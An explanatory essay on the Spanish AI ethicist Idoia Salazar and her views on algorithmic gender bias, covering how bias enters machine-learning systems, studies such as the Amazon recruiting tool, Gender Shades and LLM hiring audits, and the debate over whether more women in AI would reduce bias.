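# Idoia Salazar on algorithmic bias, gender and women in artificial intelligence

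## Who is Idoia Salazar, and what does bias in an AI system mean?

Idoia Salazar is a Spanish academic who works on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. She teaches at CEU San Pablo University, a private university in Madrid, and presides over the Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence, or OdiseIA, which began work in 2019. One of her subjects is algorithmic bias, a systematic difference in how a computer system treats or serves groups of people. Such bias is discriminatory when it unjustifiably disadvantages people because of a trait such as sex, race or age.

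### From journalism to AI ethics

Salazar came to AI from the media. An early biography, Science Media Hub's *Idoia Ana Salazar García*, lists a doctorate in journalism, a post in CEU San Pablo's School of Communication and a job as head of research and development at Prisa Digital, the online arm of a large Spanish media group. At the university, she leads a research group on the social impact of AI and robotics.

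Her four books also move from the internet to AI. *The Depths of the Internet* is about information that search engines miss, and *The Revolution of the Robots* is about how AI and robotics will affect the future. Global CIO Forum's *Dr. Idoia Salazar* also lists *The Algorithm and I*, about how people can live alongside intelligent machines, and *The Myth of the Algorithm*, which she wrote with Richard Benjamins, then in charge of the responsible use of AI at the telecoms company Telefónica. Nothing in her biographies suggests that she has built AI systems herself, so her claims about how they behave need checking against the work of people who have measured that behaviour.

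### OdiseIA and its backers

OdiseIA launched on 17 September 2019 at Google Campus, a space for start-ups in Madrid. Two senior government officials attended. Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation whose director general joined the board, announced OdiseIA as an independent, non-profit association of companies, universities, institutions and individuals. Besides Salazar and Benjamins, the first board included the journalist Mar Cabra, the computer scientist Asunción Gómez, a colonel who specialises in cybersecurity and a former IBM engineer. Tecnalia, a Basque research centre that works with OdiseIA, gives the founding year in its announcement *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in companies*.

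Salazar signed herself "founder" at the time, and most of her later biographies use the same word. Science Media Hub and Global CIO Forum call her a "co-founder", which better fits the number of people on that first board. By October 2026 a sister organisation, OdiseIA4Good, was also operating. OdiseIA (2026) describes it as the "evolution" of the observatory, with Salazar as president and chief executive, though the two are still listed together as promoters of the same projects.

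OdiseIA's funding is harder to trace. Before it became an independent association, OdiseIA ran a crowdfunding campaign, which Punt TIC, a Catalan network of digital centres, advertised. Companies also joined as members. When the oil company Cepsa joined to lead a working group on AI and sustainability, Industry EMEA reported that OdiseIA's members were more than 15 Spanish companies, universities and institutions. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported OdiseIA's first hackathon for vulnerable groups in February 2025, according to Fundación Pablo VI, which hosted it. OdiseIA worked with Google and Fundación Pablo VI again on the 2026 edition, which had about 40 teams.

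A second public appeal, for an OdiseIA4Good foundation, raised €172 from four backers against a minimum of €33,000, according to the crowdfunding site Goteo. These sources do not provide a complete list of funders or a figure for any company's support. Still, it is fairly clear that an observatory that monitors the social effects of AI has had help from at least one of the largest companies that make it. OdiseIA also has a cooperation agreement with CEU San Pablo, Salazar's own employer. As OdiseIA's president, she sits with two of the university's deans on the committee that, according to Fundación Pablo VI, oversees the agreement.

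### Public roles and a private company

Several of Salazar's other roles relate directly to bias. Dating them takes care, because her biographies differ and most are undated. madri+d's undated page *Idoia Salazar García* lists the observatory, the university, her place among the experts of the European Parliament's AI observatory and her role as a founding member of the journal *AI and Ethics*. It does not mention Spanish regulation.

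That work turns up in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Idoia Salazar*, which has no date either. There she is working on Spain's AI certification initiative and on its regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies try out AI rules on real systems. Tech Show Madrid's *Idoia Salazar*, also undated, calls the certification scheme the National Seal and adds three more roles:

- the design of AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence;
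- membership of Women4Ethical AI, a UNESCO network of experts that promotes gender equality in AI;
- the directorship of a university chair on the challenges and risks of generative AI.

The World Economic Forum's *Idoia Ana Salazar Garcia*, which has a 2026 footer, repeats that text almost word for word, including the claim that she is "currently" working on the sandbox, the seal and AESIA. Because the sentence is copied, it is poor evidence that the work was still going on in 2026. The biographies give no start or end dates for these three government projects, and they do not say whether she was a paid contractor, an adviser or a volunteer. Her membership of Women4Ethical AI comes from the same undated text, so it is just as hard to date. Her presidency of OdiseIA is easier to date, because DES-SHOW's *Idoia Salazar*, a speaker's page for a June 2025 conference in Málaga, gives it as her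 position.

According to her World Economic Forum biography, Salazar is also co-founder and co-chief executive of Raight.ai, a company that works on responsible-AI projects internationally. The Tech Show Madrid text does not mention this role. Such a company earns money when organisations decide they need help with AI ethics, so Salazar has a commercial interest in the field she comments on and in some of the remedies she recommends. The company does not necessarily explain her opinions, since she was already asking developers to check their data for bias in 2019, and her early biography at Science Media Hub does not mention Raight.ai.

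### Her attitude to AI

Salazar is optimistic about AI. In *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA*, an interview for the news agency EFE, she told Casado (2026) that humanity will disappear if it doesn't use AI, because the world cannot face problems like climate change or health crises without the best technologies. That reason supports using AI, but much less strongly than the talk of extinction implies, and it leaves open whether any particular system treats people fairly. But in October 2026 she also said that the years of talk about AI's risks had been justified, and that the next step was to make it an ally. In December she warned against mistaking a chatbot's simulated affection for feeling, as Baena (2026) reported in *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA*.

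She made much the same argument at OdiseIA's launch. In an article for Fundación Pablo VI, she compared AI to the printing press and the washing machine, describing it as a technology that improves people's lives and does not replace them. She wrote that algorithms might draw better-founded conclusions from data than a person could, but that they could not put a decision in context or supply the ethics that make it acceptable to society.

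In the same article, Salazar argued that since an engineer usually designs the algorithm, that engineer or the team should supervise the data it uses, using other algorithms or human review, to prevent biases that could harm people because of their race, sex or ideology. The method would depend on the system's purpose. She places the problem in the data, which is one source of bias. Other sources are easier to see once it is clear how a system learns.

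### How a system learns, and where bias enters

Most current AI systems learn patterns from examples, called training data, and later apply those patterns to new cases. To build a system that assesses job applicants, for instance, developers collect past cases instead of writing a rule that separates promising applicants from unpromising ones. In the simplest arrangement, each case pairs facts about a person (degree, experience, last job) with an outcome (hired or not hired).

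During training, the program gives each fact about a past case a weight, uses the weights to predict the outcome, compares the prediction with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the predictions stop improving. Developers then use the final weights to predict outcomes for new people. The large language models behind chatbots are first trained in a similar way, but to predict the next word of a text.

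The training loop only reduces the system's error against the record of past decisions. It has no step that separates good reasons for those decisions from bad ones. If managers spent twenty years turning down capable women, a system that does the same will score well for accuracy.

The data is the obvious place for bias to enter, and this can happen without anyone being prejudiced. A speech recogniser trained on few female voices will probably make more mistakes with women because it has fewer examples to learn from. In the hiring case, by contrast, there are plenty of records, but the decisions in them are unfair.

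Bias can also enter through the choice of what to predict. An employer wants to know who will do the job well, but no database records that directly, so the developers have to pick something they can count, such as a manager's rating or whether the person was still with the company after five years. The second measure can be unfair to women even though it looks neutral. If women left more often because the company dealt badly with maternity leave, a system that predicts staying will mark women down for the company's failing. Every entry in the data may be correct, so a check on the data of the kind Salazar asked for in 2019 could easily miss the problem.

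Bias can also come from how people use a system's scores. If an applicant is scored as likely to leave, one company might offer flexible hours while another rejects the application. Someone also has to choose the cut-off score, and a small change in it can exclude far more of one group than of another. Recruiters may overrule low scores for candidates they like, or use a system built on applications from engineers to sort applications from nurses.

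A difference between groups can be fair. Few people would object to a program that sends most of its breast screening invitations to women. The key word in the definition of discriminatory bias is "unjustifiably". Statistics can show that a gap exists and how large it is, but they can't settle whether it is justified. People have to argue about the reasons for it.

### How a system can disadvantage women without knowing their sex

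Deleting sex from the data is a common first idea, but often fails to remove bias. An invented example shows why. A company has records of 2,000 past applicants, half of them women, and the men and women are equally capable. Its managers hired 60 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. They ignored career breaks, which were more common among the women.

| Past applicants | Number | Hired |
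|---|---|---|
| Men without a career break | 800 | 480 |
| Men with a career break | 200 | 120 |
| Women without a career break | 400 | 120 |
| Women with a career break | 600 | 180 |

Before training, the company removes names and sex but leaves in the field for career breaks, so the system can compare only people who have taken a break with people who haven't. The managers hired 600 of the 1,200 people without a break (50 per cent) and 300 of the 800 people with one (37.5 per cent). A career break seems to lower a person's chances, so the system learns to give a lower score to anyone who has taken one.

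Yet no manager penalized anyone for a break. Men with a break did exactly as well as men without one, and the same was true of women. The field helps predict the outcome only because it correlates with gender. It is a proxy, a piece of data that reveals a trait the system was not given directly.

Suppose the next applicants follow the same pattern and the company interviews only those with the higher score, the people without a break. It will then interview 80 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. The new system favours men by two to one, as the old managers did, although it has no record of anyone's sex. It also turns away one man in five, which makes the rule look more neutral. European equality law calls this indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't show a good enough reason for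 it.

The company could delete career breaks too. But the subject of a degree, part-time work, a sports club and the wording of a CV are also clues to an applicant's sex. They are weaker clues, but a system can combine many of them into a strong one. Amazon had this problem in practice with a recruiting tool that it later abandoned. Removing every clue would leave little to judge applicants by.

A company that deletes applicants' sex from its data also cannot work out the 80 and the 40 per cent, so it may never find the gap. To run a bias audit, a structured test of whether a system's results or errors differ between groups, it needs the information it deleted, or at least a good estimate of it.

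## How does Salazar explain discrimination by AI systems?

Salazar attributes discrimination by AI systems to people. In her view, software has no intentions, so when a system treats women worse than men, it is usually because prejudice in society got into the data and someone failed to catch it.

Salazar gave her fullest explanation in *¿Necesitan tener ética los robots?* (2021) ("Do robots need to have ethics?"). She wrote the article with Juan José Escribano Otero, a computer scientist at the Universidad Europea de Madrid who directs OdiseIA's work on inclusive AI. They argue that machines have no consciousness, so the original programmer has to set the ethical limits at every stage, from choosing and reviewing the data to designing the model and checking the result. But people are often careless about reviewing the data.

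### The 2021 account

Salazar and Escribano write that bias can enter at any point, but they highlight the stages where developers define the model, collect the data and prepare it for use. If the definition of the problem is vague, the development team fills the gaps with its own perceptions, beliefs and culture.

In data collection, they distinguish between an unrepresentative sample and prejudice hidden in the data. Their example of a bad sample is a program that reads emotions from faces, trained on photographs from Google's image search. China blocks Google, so they expect the search to return few Chinese faces. The program would then probably misread Han Chinese people, about a fifth of the world's population, more often than white people. That expectation about the search is doubtful, because many websites outside China have photographs of Chinese people. But they are right that a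 huge dataset can still leave people out, and that collecting more data from the same place won't help.

They think this kind of bias is fairly simple to fix. Developers can either collect a representative sample or present the program as trained on white faces and intended only for white faces. The second option makes the product's description more accurate, but it doesn't help the people left out, and a customer could still use the program on everybody.

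Hidden prejudice is much harder to prevent, according to Salazar and Escribano, because nobody designs it. They describe an experiment in which the laboratory Bikolabs gave commercial image-recognition programs pairs of photographs of a man and a woman in similar poses. The programs labelled the object in the person's hand a drill when they identified the person as a man and a hair dryer when they identified a woman. Training photographs in which women held most of the hair dryers would be enough to cause this difference.

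Salazar and Escribano list "elimination of biases" among the measures that nearly all codes of AI ethics recommend, but they define it as being able to detect decisions based on irrelevant and unacceptable characteristics, which is much less demanding than eliminating bias. They end hopefully, calling AI a faithful mirror of humanity and adding that people who dislike the reflection have a chance to change it.

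### From the programmer to the company

Her other statements are shorter and emphasize data more. Anaya Multimedia's *El algoritmo y yo* (*The Algorithm and I*) dates from 2021 or later, since it covers the European Commission's proposal for an AI law. It advises professionals to train a system on data that represents the people it will serve. In its example, a health service has old records of psychological treatment, mostly of white patients. An algorithm could learn from these records that white people need help and black people don't. If the service then used the algorithm to decide whom to offer treatment, the service would discriminate by race.

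In 2023 Salazar gave more attention to the people who use AI. Sales (2023), in *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA*, asked six Spanish specialists about the ethical challenges of AI. Óscar Corcho, a professor of AI in Madrid, named bias as the main one. Salazar began with human oversight, because people tend to trust AI too much. She then said that discrimination can occur when people do not use, clean and review data properly.

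She returned to the subject in an essay on the "dark side" of AI for *Telos*, the magazine of Fundación Telefónica. She writes that systems trained on data that reflects society's prejudices may perpetuate or worsen them, especially without proper supervision. *Telos*'s copy has no byline, but a reprint, *Los sesgos y la manipulación lideran el lado oscuro de la IA*, names her as the author and *Telos* as the original publisher. The essay mentions the EU's AI Act, so it dates from August 2024 or later. A shorter essay under her name in Innovaspain's *Anuario de la Innovación en España* repeats much of the *Telos* text and adds that the prejudices in data are traces of historical injustice.

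Salazar gives much the same cause as in 2021, but she has changed her mind, or at least her emphasis, about who is responsible. She and Escribano had made the original programmer responsible for the ethical limits. In the *Telos* essay, responsibility lies with the companies and public bodies that develop or use AI. This is an improvement, because a programmer rarely decides whether a bank will buy a system or what the bank will do with the scores.

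### Amazon and Apple Card

Salazar's main example in the *Telos* essay is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed, which she describes incorrectly. She writes that the algorithm, which selected candidates for software development jobs, seemed to admit only young white men and to reject everyone else automatically. She links to a 2018 BBC Mundo story whose headline is about an Amazon algorithm that doesn't like women. When Salazar and Escribano cited the same story in 2021, they mentioned only discrimination by sex.

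Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters broke the story in October 2018. He reported that the tool gave applicants one to five stars, and that Amazon had trained it on CVs sent to the company over ten years, most of them by men. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers made it neutral to those particular words, but they could not be sure that it wouldn't mark women down because of other proxies for gender. Reuters did not report that the tool let through only young white men.

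The case also fits the 2021 theory less neatly than Salazar and Escribano suggest. They say the algorithm learned its behaviour from Amazon's past discrimination in recruitment. That may be so, but if most of the CVs came from men, the tool could have learned to prefer men's CVs even if Amazon's recruiters had been fair. This makes it hard to tell apart the two data problems they distinguish, an unrepresentative sample and hidden prejudice.

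Her other example also needs correcting. She writes that the algorithm behind Apple Card, a credit card managed by Goldman Sachs, gave women much lower credit limits than men with the same income and credit profile. Customers complained of this in 2019, but New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. Neither mistake refutes the claim that systems learn prejudice from data, but the claim needs better evidence than these two examples.

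### Testing the mirror

Some of that evidence could come from testing chatbots directly. From December 2023 to December 2024, a team led from Miguel Hernández University in Elche looked for gender bias in chatbots' writing, in a project called LOVELACE. Spain's Institute of Women, a government body, funded the work and published it as Carrillo Murcia, Vicente Ripoll and colleagues' *Desarrollo de métodos de evaluación del sesgo de género en los chatbots*. The researchers wrote and piloted a set of prompts, gave them to chatbots including ChatGPT, Mistral, Grok, Copilot and Gemini, and analysed the answers with language-processing software.

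The project had three parts. In one, the researchers told ChatGPT-4o that it was a lecturer at a Spanish university and asked it for short case studies in fields such as civil law and business negotiation. They chose situations where stereotypes are likely, such as a road accident, and examined the roles, behaviour and feelings the chatbot gave women and men. They also checked whether it could find bias in its own texts. Another part tested whether better prompts would make ChatGPT and Mistral write more inclusively. The last dealt with virtual patients for training health students, since some illnesses take a different form in women.

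In *Detecting and Reducing Gender Bias in Spanish Texts Generated with ChatGPT*, Carrillo, Fernández and colleagues (2024) looked separately at inclusive language and traditional male and female roles. The distinction matters in Spanish because the masculine plural also refers to mixed groups. A chatbot could write *los médicos* for a mixed group of doctors and still give women half the senior posts, or it could use inclusive language and still make every nurse a woman.

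Tests like these can show that a chatbot stereotypes people, but not whether the stereotype comes from the training data, the company's later adjustments to the model, or the prompt. Carrillo Murcia and colleagues also planned a blind comparison between chatbots' answers and people's, but they ran only a pilot with a few people, so LOVELACE doesn't show whether chatbots stereotype more than people do.

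A hiring study published in the journal *PNAS* provides firmer numbers. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) collected experts' reactions to it in November. The researchers ran audit experiments, which typically compare how a system treats applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's sex. Josep Curto, who teaches at the Open University of Catalonia, rated the study highly, partly because the researchers had registered their design in advance.

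Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, compared the language models to a mirror of the labour market, as Salazar and Escribano had. The models gave candidates lower scores in occupations where their sex was a minority. In the most segregated occupations, the difference in scores was about 2.7 per cent. Where women hold fewer than 10 per cent of the jobs, female candidates were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first filter. The gap in recommended pay averaged 1.6 per cent, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000.

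The penalties for women and for men nearly cancel out, so a model can look fair on average even if it is unfair in every occupation. Carrasco thinks this is why earlier studies contradicted one another.

All of this is good evidence for Salazar's view that AI reflects society, although her examples don't suggest that AI can also penalise men. It gives less support to her warning that AI may make prejudice worse, because the pay gap in the experiment was far smaller than the real one. But the biases built up from the writing of the CV to the shortlist, and even a small penalty can exclude many people if employers apply it automatically to thousands of applications.

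The researchers also tried to correct the models with instructions. According to SMC España, telling a model to be neutral made almost no difference, which fits the idea that hidden prejudice is hard to remove. Telling it to favour women changed the scores by more than 20 per cent, at least seven times the original gap. So an employer's instruction can affect the scores much more than what the model learned in training, and an explanation based only on the data leaves this out.

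### Is the data to blame?

Several Spanish researchers made a broader version of that objection at a seminar on gender and algorithmic justice in September 2021, which La Marea reported. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, a co-founder of AlgorithmWatch, said that bias arises for as long as a system is in use, for instance when people change their behaviour to get round it. A good design is therefore not enough, and the system needs upkeep, like a motorway. She didn't believe anyone could build a neutral system, and thought the best people can do is know what bias a system has and compensate for it.

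Gemma Galdón, president of the Éticas foundation, questioned whether some of these systems should be used at all. She complained that institutions were applying very simple algorithms to very complex settings, and said that a system for measuring the efficiency of supermarket staff could not also be used in a court or a school. Jaume-Palasí had a similar worry about using the records of similar people to predict who will reoffend. Such a system uses the past to organise the future, and would still do so with cleaner data.

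The example in *El algoritmo y yo* shows how blaming data can hide someone's decision. The health service's records show who received psychological treatment, not who needed it. If black people had less access to psychologists, even records covering the whole population would lead the algorithm to the same false conclusion. The mistake was a person's decision to use past treatment as a measure of need.

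Salazar has a partial reply. She and Escribano included the definition of the problem among their causes, but they blamed vagueness, and a precise definition, such as "still with the company after five years", can also be unfair. *El algoritmo y yo* also discusses a choice that designers make about errors. Data scientists usually try to minimise false positives and false negatives together, but that makes sense only if both do equal harm. With COVID-19, missing an infected person was much worse than confining a healthy one. In the *Telos* essay, Salazar calls for monitoring throughout a system's life, including after release, which is close to Jaume-Palasí's position.

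Salazar gives less of an answer to Galdón. In 2021 she and Escribano wrote that "can" must give way to "should", and gave robot judges as an example of a technology that people might decide not to pursue. Yet she told Sales that companies don't have the option of not using AI, and she wrote in *Telos* that we can no longer refuse to let it into our lives. Those remarks are about AI in general, so she could consistently reject a particular use of it. But the essay offers no test for when an employer should drop a biased system instead of trying to repair it.

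### Are people any better?

An employer who drops a biased system has to go back to human recruiters, who may be biased too. Salazar comes close to comparing the two. Her 2019 article contrasted algorithms' skill with data with people's grasp of context and ethics. In 2021 she and Escribano wrote that people have made some catastrophic decisions, and hoped that AI might help them make better ones. They also described an algorithm that uncovered "involuntary racism" in a medical test that had mislabelled the pain of patients from different ethnic groups. In the *Telos* essay she returns to ethics, where she gives people the advantage. She does not compare a system's discrimination with that of a recruiter or judge deciding the same cases in any of these passages.

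Ricardo Baeza, a professor at Pompeu Fabra University who sat on the Spanish government's AI council, pointed out at the 2021 seminar that human decisions are noisy as well as biased. A judge may give two people different sentences for the same act because of a bad mood or a bad night's sleep, while an algorithm treats identical cases the same way. La Marea quotes him as saying that noise is sometimes worse than bias. He cited an American study in which, by his account, an algorithm was more biased than the judges but fairer overall because it had no noise. Using it could have cut crime by 25 per cent or sent fewer people to prison.

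It may seem odd that a more biased system could do better, but the arithmetic is simple. If noise is the standard deviation of the errors, the average squared error of a set of decisions is:

error = bias² + noise²

Suppose judges give one group of defendants sentences that average one month too long, with a standard deviation of three months. Their mean squared error is 1² + 3² = 10. An algorithm that always adds exactly two months has a mean squared error of 2² + 0² = 4. The algorithm is twice as biased as the judges, but its overall error is smaller.

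It may not be fairer, because the group now serves an average of two extra months instead of one, and a formula that rewards consistency adds no special penalty for that. Consistency can also do harm in hiring. If one prejudiced recruiter turns a woman down, she may get a fair hearing at the next company, but if every company uses the same system, she will get the same low score everywhere.

It may also be harder for her to object. Margarita Padilla, a computer engineer at the seminar, gave the example of a judge in a rape case who remarks that the victim was wearing a miniskirt. The judge's prejudice is at least visible, so other people can argue against it. If a system refuses someone a loan or a mortgage without giving reasons, that person has nothing to challenge.

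## What does she say about the shortage of women in AI, and would more women reduce bias?

No dated statement by Salazar about the number of women in AI has come to light, whether from an interview, a panel on women in technology, or a talk around 11 February (the International Day of Women and Girls in Science) or 8 March (International Women's Day). She speaks in public often, and not every talk is transcribed, so she may well have discussed it, but that isn't enough to credit her with a position.

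People who discuss the subject often fail to separate the claims that few women work in AI, that this is unfair, and that it makes AI systems more biased. Any of these could be true without the others. There might be few women because most of them prefer other work, which would not obviously be unfair. Or employers might be unfairly shutting women out without making the systems any more biased.

### What Salazar has said

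Neither the headline nor the summary of Salazar's most recent interview mentions women who work in AI, although Baena published the interview on 4 December 2026 on EFEminista, the EFE news agency's site about women and equality. The headline quotes Salazar as saying that no AI loves you, it only calculates you. EFE's summary of her September interview with Casado doesn't mention women who work in AI either.

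Salazar has written about AI that discriminates against women, which is a different subject from the shortage of women in AI. In *En busca de la inteligencia artificial ética*, she again blames prejudiced data and poor supervision. She proposes making the public and professionals more aware of the risks and using tools that prevent them from the design stage onward. The passage on bias does not mention the sex of the people who design the systems.

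In her 2021 article with Escribano, Salazar comes closest to predicting that more women would reduce bias. They wrote that a development team fills the gaps in a vague problem with its own perceptions, beliefs and culture. If they are right, it matters who is on the team. But to conclude that more women would mean less bias, she would also have to show that women bring different perceptions to the problem, that those perceptions lead to fairer choices, and that the women have enough authority for others to act on those perceptions.

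### Women4Ethical AI

Salazar's World Economic Forum biography lists her as a member of Women4Ethical AI, which UNESCO set up to help governments and companies give women an equal part in designing, using and deploying AI. It started with 17 women from universities, civil society, business and regulators. They share research, collect examples of good practice and promote UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which has a chapter on gender. Under the Recommendation, governments should set aside public money for schemes that promote equality.

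The network wants both more women in AI and algorithms that don't discriminate. Salazar's membership suggests that she sympathises with those aims. It doesn't show that she thinks having more women in AI would make algorithms less discriminatory, since people can support both aims for separate reasons.

AESIA, which Salazar helped design, now has a working group on women and AI, according to the University of Deusto's *Deusto takes part in the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial* (2026), but the group's aims are also not statements by her.

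### How few women work in AI?

The number of women in AI depends heavily on who counts as working in the field. Surasky (2026), in *Trailblazing Women in AI (Part 1 of 2)*, cites UNESCO's figure that women were 31.7 per cent of the world's researchers in 2022, but this covers all fields of research, not just AI.

*Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025) found that women were 29.4 per cent of LinkedIn members who listed AI engineering skills, up from 23.5 per cent in 2018. *AI's Missing Link* (2024), by the Berlin think tank interface, analysed about 1.6 million AI professionals and found that 22 per cent were women. Among those in senior executive posts, the share was below 14 per cent.

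| Who is counted | Place and year | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in all fields | World, 2022 | 31.7% |
| LinkedIn members listing AI engineering skills | World, 2025 | 29.4% |
| AI professionals in interface's dataset | World, 2024 | 22% |
| Senior executives in AI | World, 2024 | Under 14% |
| Computing and communications specialists | EU, 2024 | 19.5% |

The LinkedIn figure is based on what people write about themselves, and it leaves out anyone without a profile. If men are quicker to list skills they have only partly learned, it will understate women's share. It also doesn't measure seniority, which matters here because junior engineers seldom decide what a system should predict.

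Most figures for Spain cover computing in general. Women make up roughly a fifth of the country's computing and communications specialists, close to the European average, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. That group includes network technicians and web developers, few of whom build AI. Women's share is lower in Spanish computing degrees, at around 15 per cent, so the next generation of engineers will not close the gap unless many women come in from other subjects.

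Surasky also cites Stanford University's AI Index 2025, in which women scored below men on "skills penetration" and "talent concentration" in almost all of the 43 countries it covered. Talent concentration is roughly the percentage of a country's women on LinkedIn who have AI skills or an AI job. Both measures are easy to misread as women's share of AI jobs. If a country had 450,000 women and 550,000 men on the site, and 1 per cent of the women and 2 per cent of the men worked in AI, women would hold 4,500 of the 15,500 AI jobs, or 29 per cent, although their rate was half the men's.

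*Mujeres que hablan sobre Inteligencia Artificial en la prensa digital española (2017-2021)* (Sainz de Baranda Andújar, Gai and Franco, 2026) examines gender gaps among the people whom Spanish digital newspapers used as sources on AI. Salazar, who launched OdiseIA in 2019, was an obvious source for journalists in the last part of that period, though she may not be among the women in the study. The study measures women's visibility in the press, not their employment in AI or their opinions. A shortage of women among sources could come from a shortage of women in the field, or from journalists repeatedly choosing the same men. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing women's share of the quotations with their share of the available experts.

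### Is the shortage unfair?

That depends on why women are missing, and the evidence from science hiring is mixed. Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2012) sent 127 science professors the same application for a laboratory manager job, under either a man's or a woman's name. The professors rated the man as more competent and offered him about $30,200 a year on average, against $26,500 for the woman. But at a later career stage, Williams and Ceci (2015) found that professors preferred women by two to one when choosing between equally strong fictional candidates for tenure-track jobs.

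Neither experiment was about AI companies, and hiring is only one of the points at which women drop out. A fair interview doesn't help a girl whose school steered her away from computing at fourteen. At least some of the shortage is probably unfair, but we can't tell how much from a percentage alone.

The complaint that AI has too few women doesn't depend on the prediction that more women would reduce bias. AI jobs are well paid and influential, and if employers or schools unfairly keep women out of them, that is reason enough to stop. Campaigners who argue mainly that women will make AI fairer take a risk, because their case looks weaker every time a study finds that systems built by women are no fairer. They also make women responsible for improving the product morally, which nobody asks of men.

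### Do women write less biased programs?

The best-known direct test is an experiment by the economist Bo Cowgill and colleagues, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020). They asked about 400 AI engineers to build algorithms that predicted how well people would do in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, the quality of their training data, and whether they got a reminder that bias was possible or technical advice on dealing with it.

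Cowgill and colleagues then ran the algorithms on about 20,000 people whose real mathematics scores they knew, which gave them 8.2 million predictions to check for errors. They also altered details about the people at random to see whether an algorithm treated otherwise identical people differently.

Biased data caused most of the biased predictions, much as Salazar would expect. But about a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers working harder and responding more to incentives.

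The researchers found no evidence that women wrote less biased code than men, or that engineers from ethnic minorities did better than others. They also gave the engineers an implicit association test, which measures how readily someone connects men with careers and women with family. Engineers who showed less of this bias did not write less biased code either.

Mixed groups did have an advantage, though of an unusual kind. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar mistakes, so averaging predictions across groups cancelled out more of the errors than averaging within one group. The formula from the comparison of judges and algorithms shows why. If two algorithms have the same bias and the same amount of noise, and r is the correlation between their noise, the error of their average is:

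error = bias² + noise² × (1 + r) / 2

In an invented example, an algorithm has a bias of 2 and noise of 3, which give it an error of 4 + 9 = 13. If two algorithms by men have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the error to 12.1. If the correlation between a man's algorithm and a woman's is only 0.4, averaging those two reduces it to 10.3. The mixed pair is more accurate, but its bias is still 2 because both algorithms are biased in the same direction. If biased data caused this, adding more engineers would not remove it.

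The experiment is a limited test of diverse teams. Each engineer built a separate algorithm and the researchers combined the results afterwards, so nobody could tell a colleague that an idea was bad. The researchers also decided beforehand what to predict and where the data would come from. The experiment also dates from a time when an engineer could plausibly train a whole system alone. Many companies now adapt a large model that another company has trained, and their engineers have no say over most of the data used to train it.

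### What a mixed team could change

Amparo Alonso Betanzos, a professor of computer science at the University of A Coruña, argues that uniform design teams are a source of bias. Her argument and Cowgill's result mostly concern different stages of the work, so they conflict less than they seem to. Life experience seems most likely to matter in the many decisions a team makes before anyone writes code.

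A woman who left a job because of how it dealt with her maternity leave might object, for instance, to a plan to predict which applicants will stay for five years. A man who had thought about it could also object, and a woman without that experience might not. But if nobody objects and the company goes ahead, the code will learn the same pattern from the records whether a woman or a man wrote it.

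Later evidence from medicine links the sex of a team's members to the problems they take on. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, analysed more than 440,000 medical patents filed in the United States between 1976 and 2010. All-female teams were 35 per cent more likely than all-male teams to invent something for women's health. This is a correlation, and medical patents are not AI systems, but it supports the idea that needs go unmet when the people who have them aren't involved. It doesn't show that women would make a given hiring or credit system fairer.

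The people who label training data matter too. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a system that predicts how individual people would judge an online comment, so that a developer can choose whose judgements decide whether it is toxic. When content moderators and other practitioners chose the "juries", they picked more diverse ones, and this changed 14 per cent of the classifications. It is harder to tell whether the new classifications were fairer, because people disagree about what counts as toxic.

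Diverse staff may also notice failures that others miss. Joy Buolamwini, a black computer scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became interested in the subject when face-detection software failed to find her own face. She and Timnit Gebru later tested three commercial programs that classified faces by sex, in *Gender Shades* (2018). The error rate reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. This is probably the best example in support of Alonso Betanzos's view. However, Buolamwini and Gebru found the problem by testing the products from outside, so a company with a team of any make-up could have found it by running the same test.

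It also shows why counting women isn't enough. A company could have staffed half its team with white women and still overlooked the people its program served worst. The hiring experiment in *PNAS*, in which the models penalised men as well as women, raises a similar difficulty, because no team can include someone from every group its system might treat badly.

Hiring more women seems a worthwhile but unreliable way to reduce bias. It is most likely to help when the women join early, while the goal and the data can still change, and when they have the power to stop or change the project. If the system and its data are already fixed, adding women to the team will probably do little.

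For a more direct test based on Salazar and Escribano's theory, researchers could give mixed and single-sex teams the same vague request, such as "find us good employees", and let them choose what to predict and which data to collect. If the theory is right, and if women and men fill the gaps in the request differently, the teams' systems should reject different people.

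## What remedies does she propose, and how well do they work?

Salazar wants organisations to deal with bias while planning and building a system, and to keep checking for it afterwards. In 2021, Salazar and Escribano asked developers to set ethical limits at every stage, use representative data and work out a system's likely consequences before anyone uses it. They wanted governments to understand the technology early enough to limit the harm by law. They also said part of OdiseIA's job was to teach people about AI's real risks and benefits. Since then, Salazar has put more emphasis on human oversight and monitoring after release.

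Salazar and Escribano's table of the measures common to nearly all AI ethics codes covers more than bias. Under these measures, an algorithm should be open to audit, people should be able to trace how it reached a decision, and a person should be able to change any decision that could seriously affect someone's life. Salazar and Escribano seem to approve of these measures, but the table summarises other people's codes. It doesn't specify who should do the audit or what result would count as a failure.

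### Are organisations ready?

When MIT Sloan Management Review asked experts whether organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI, Salazar said most were not. She made an exception for some leading technology companies and highly regulated sectors. Elsewhere, she said, there were no widely accepted standards for assessing AI risk, too few experts understood both AI and risk management, and organisations underestimated how complex and serious the risks were.

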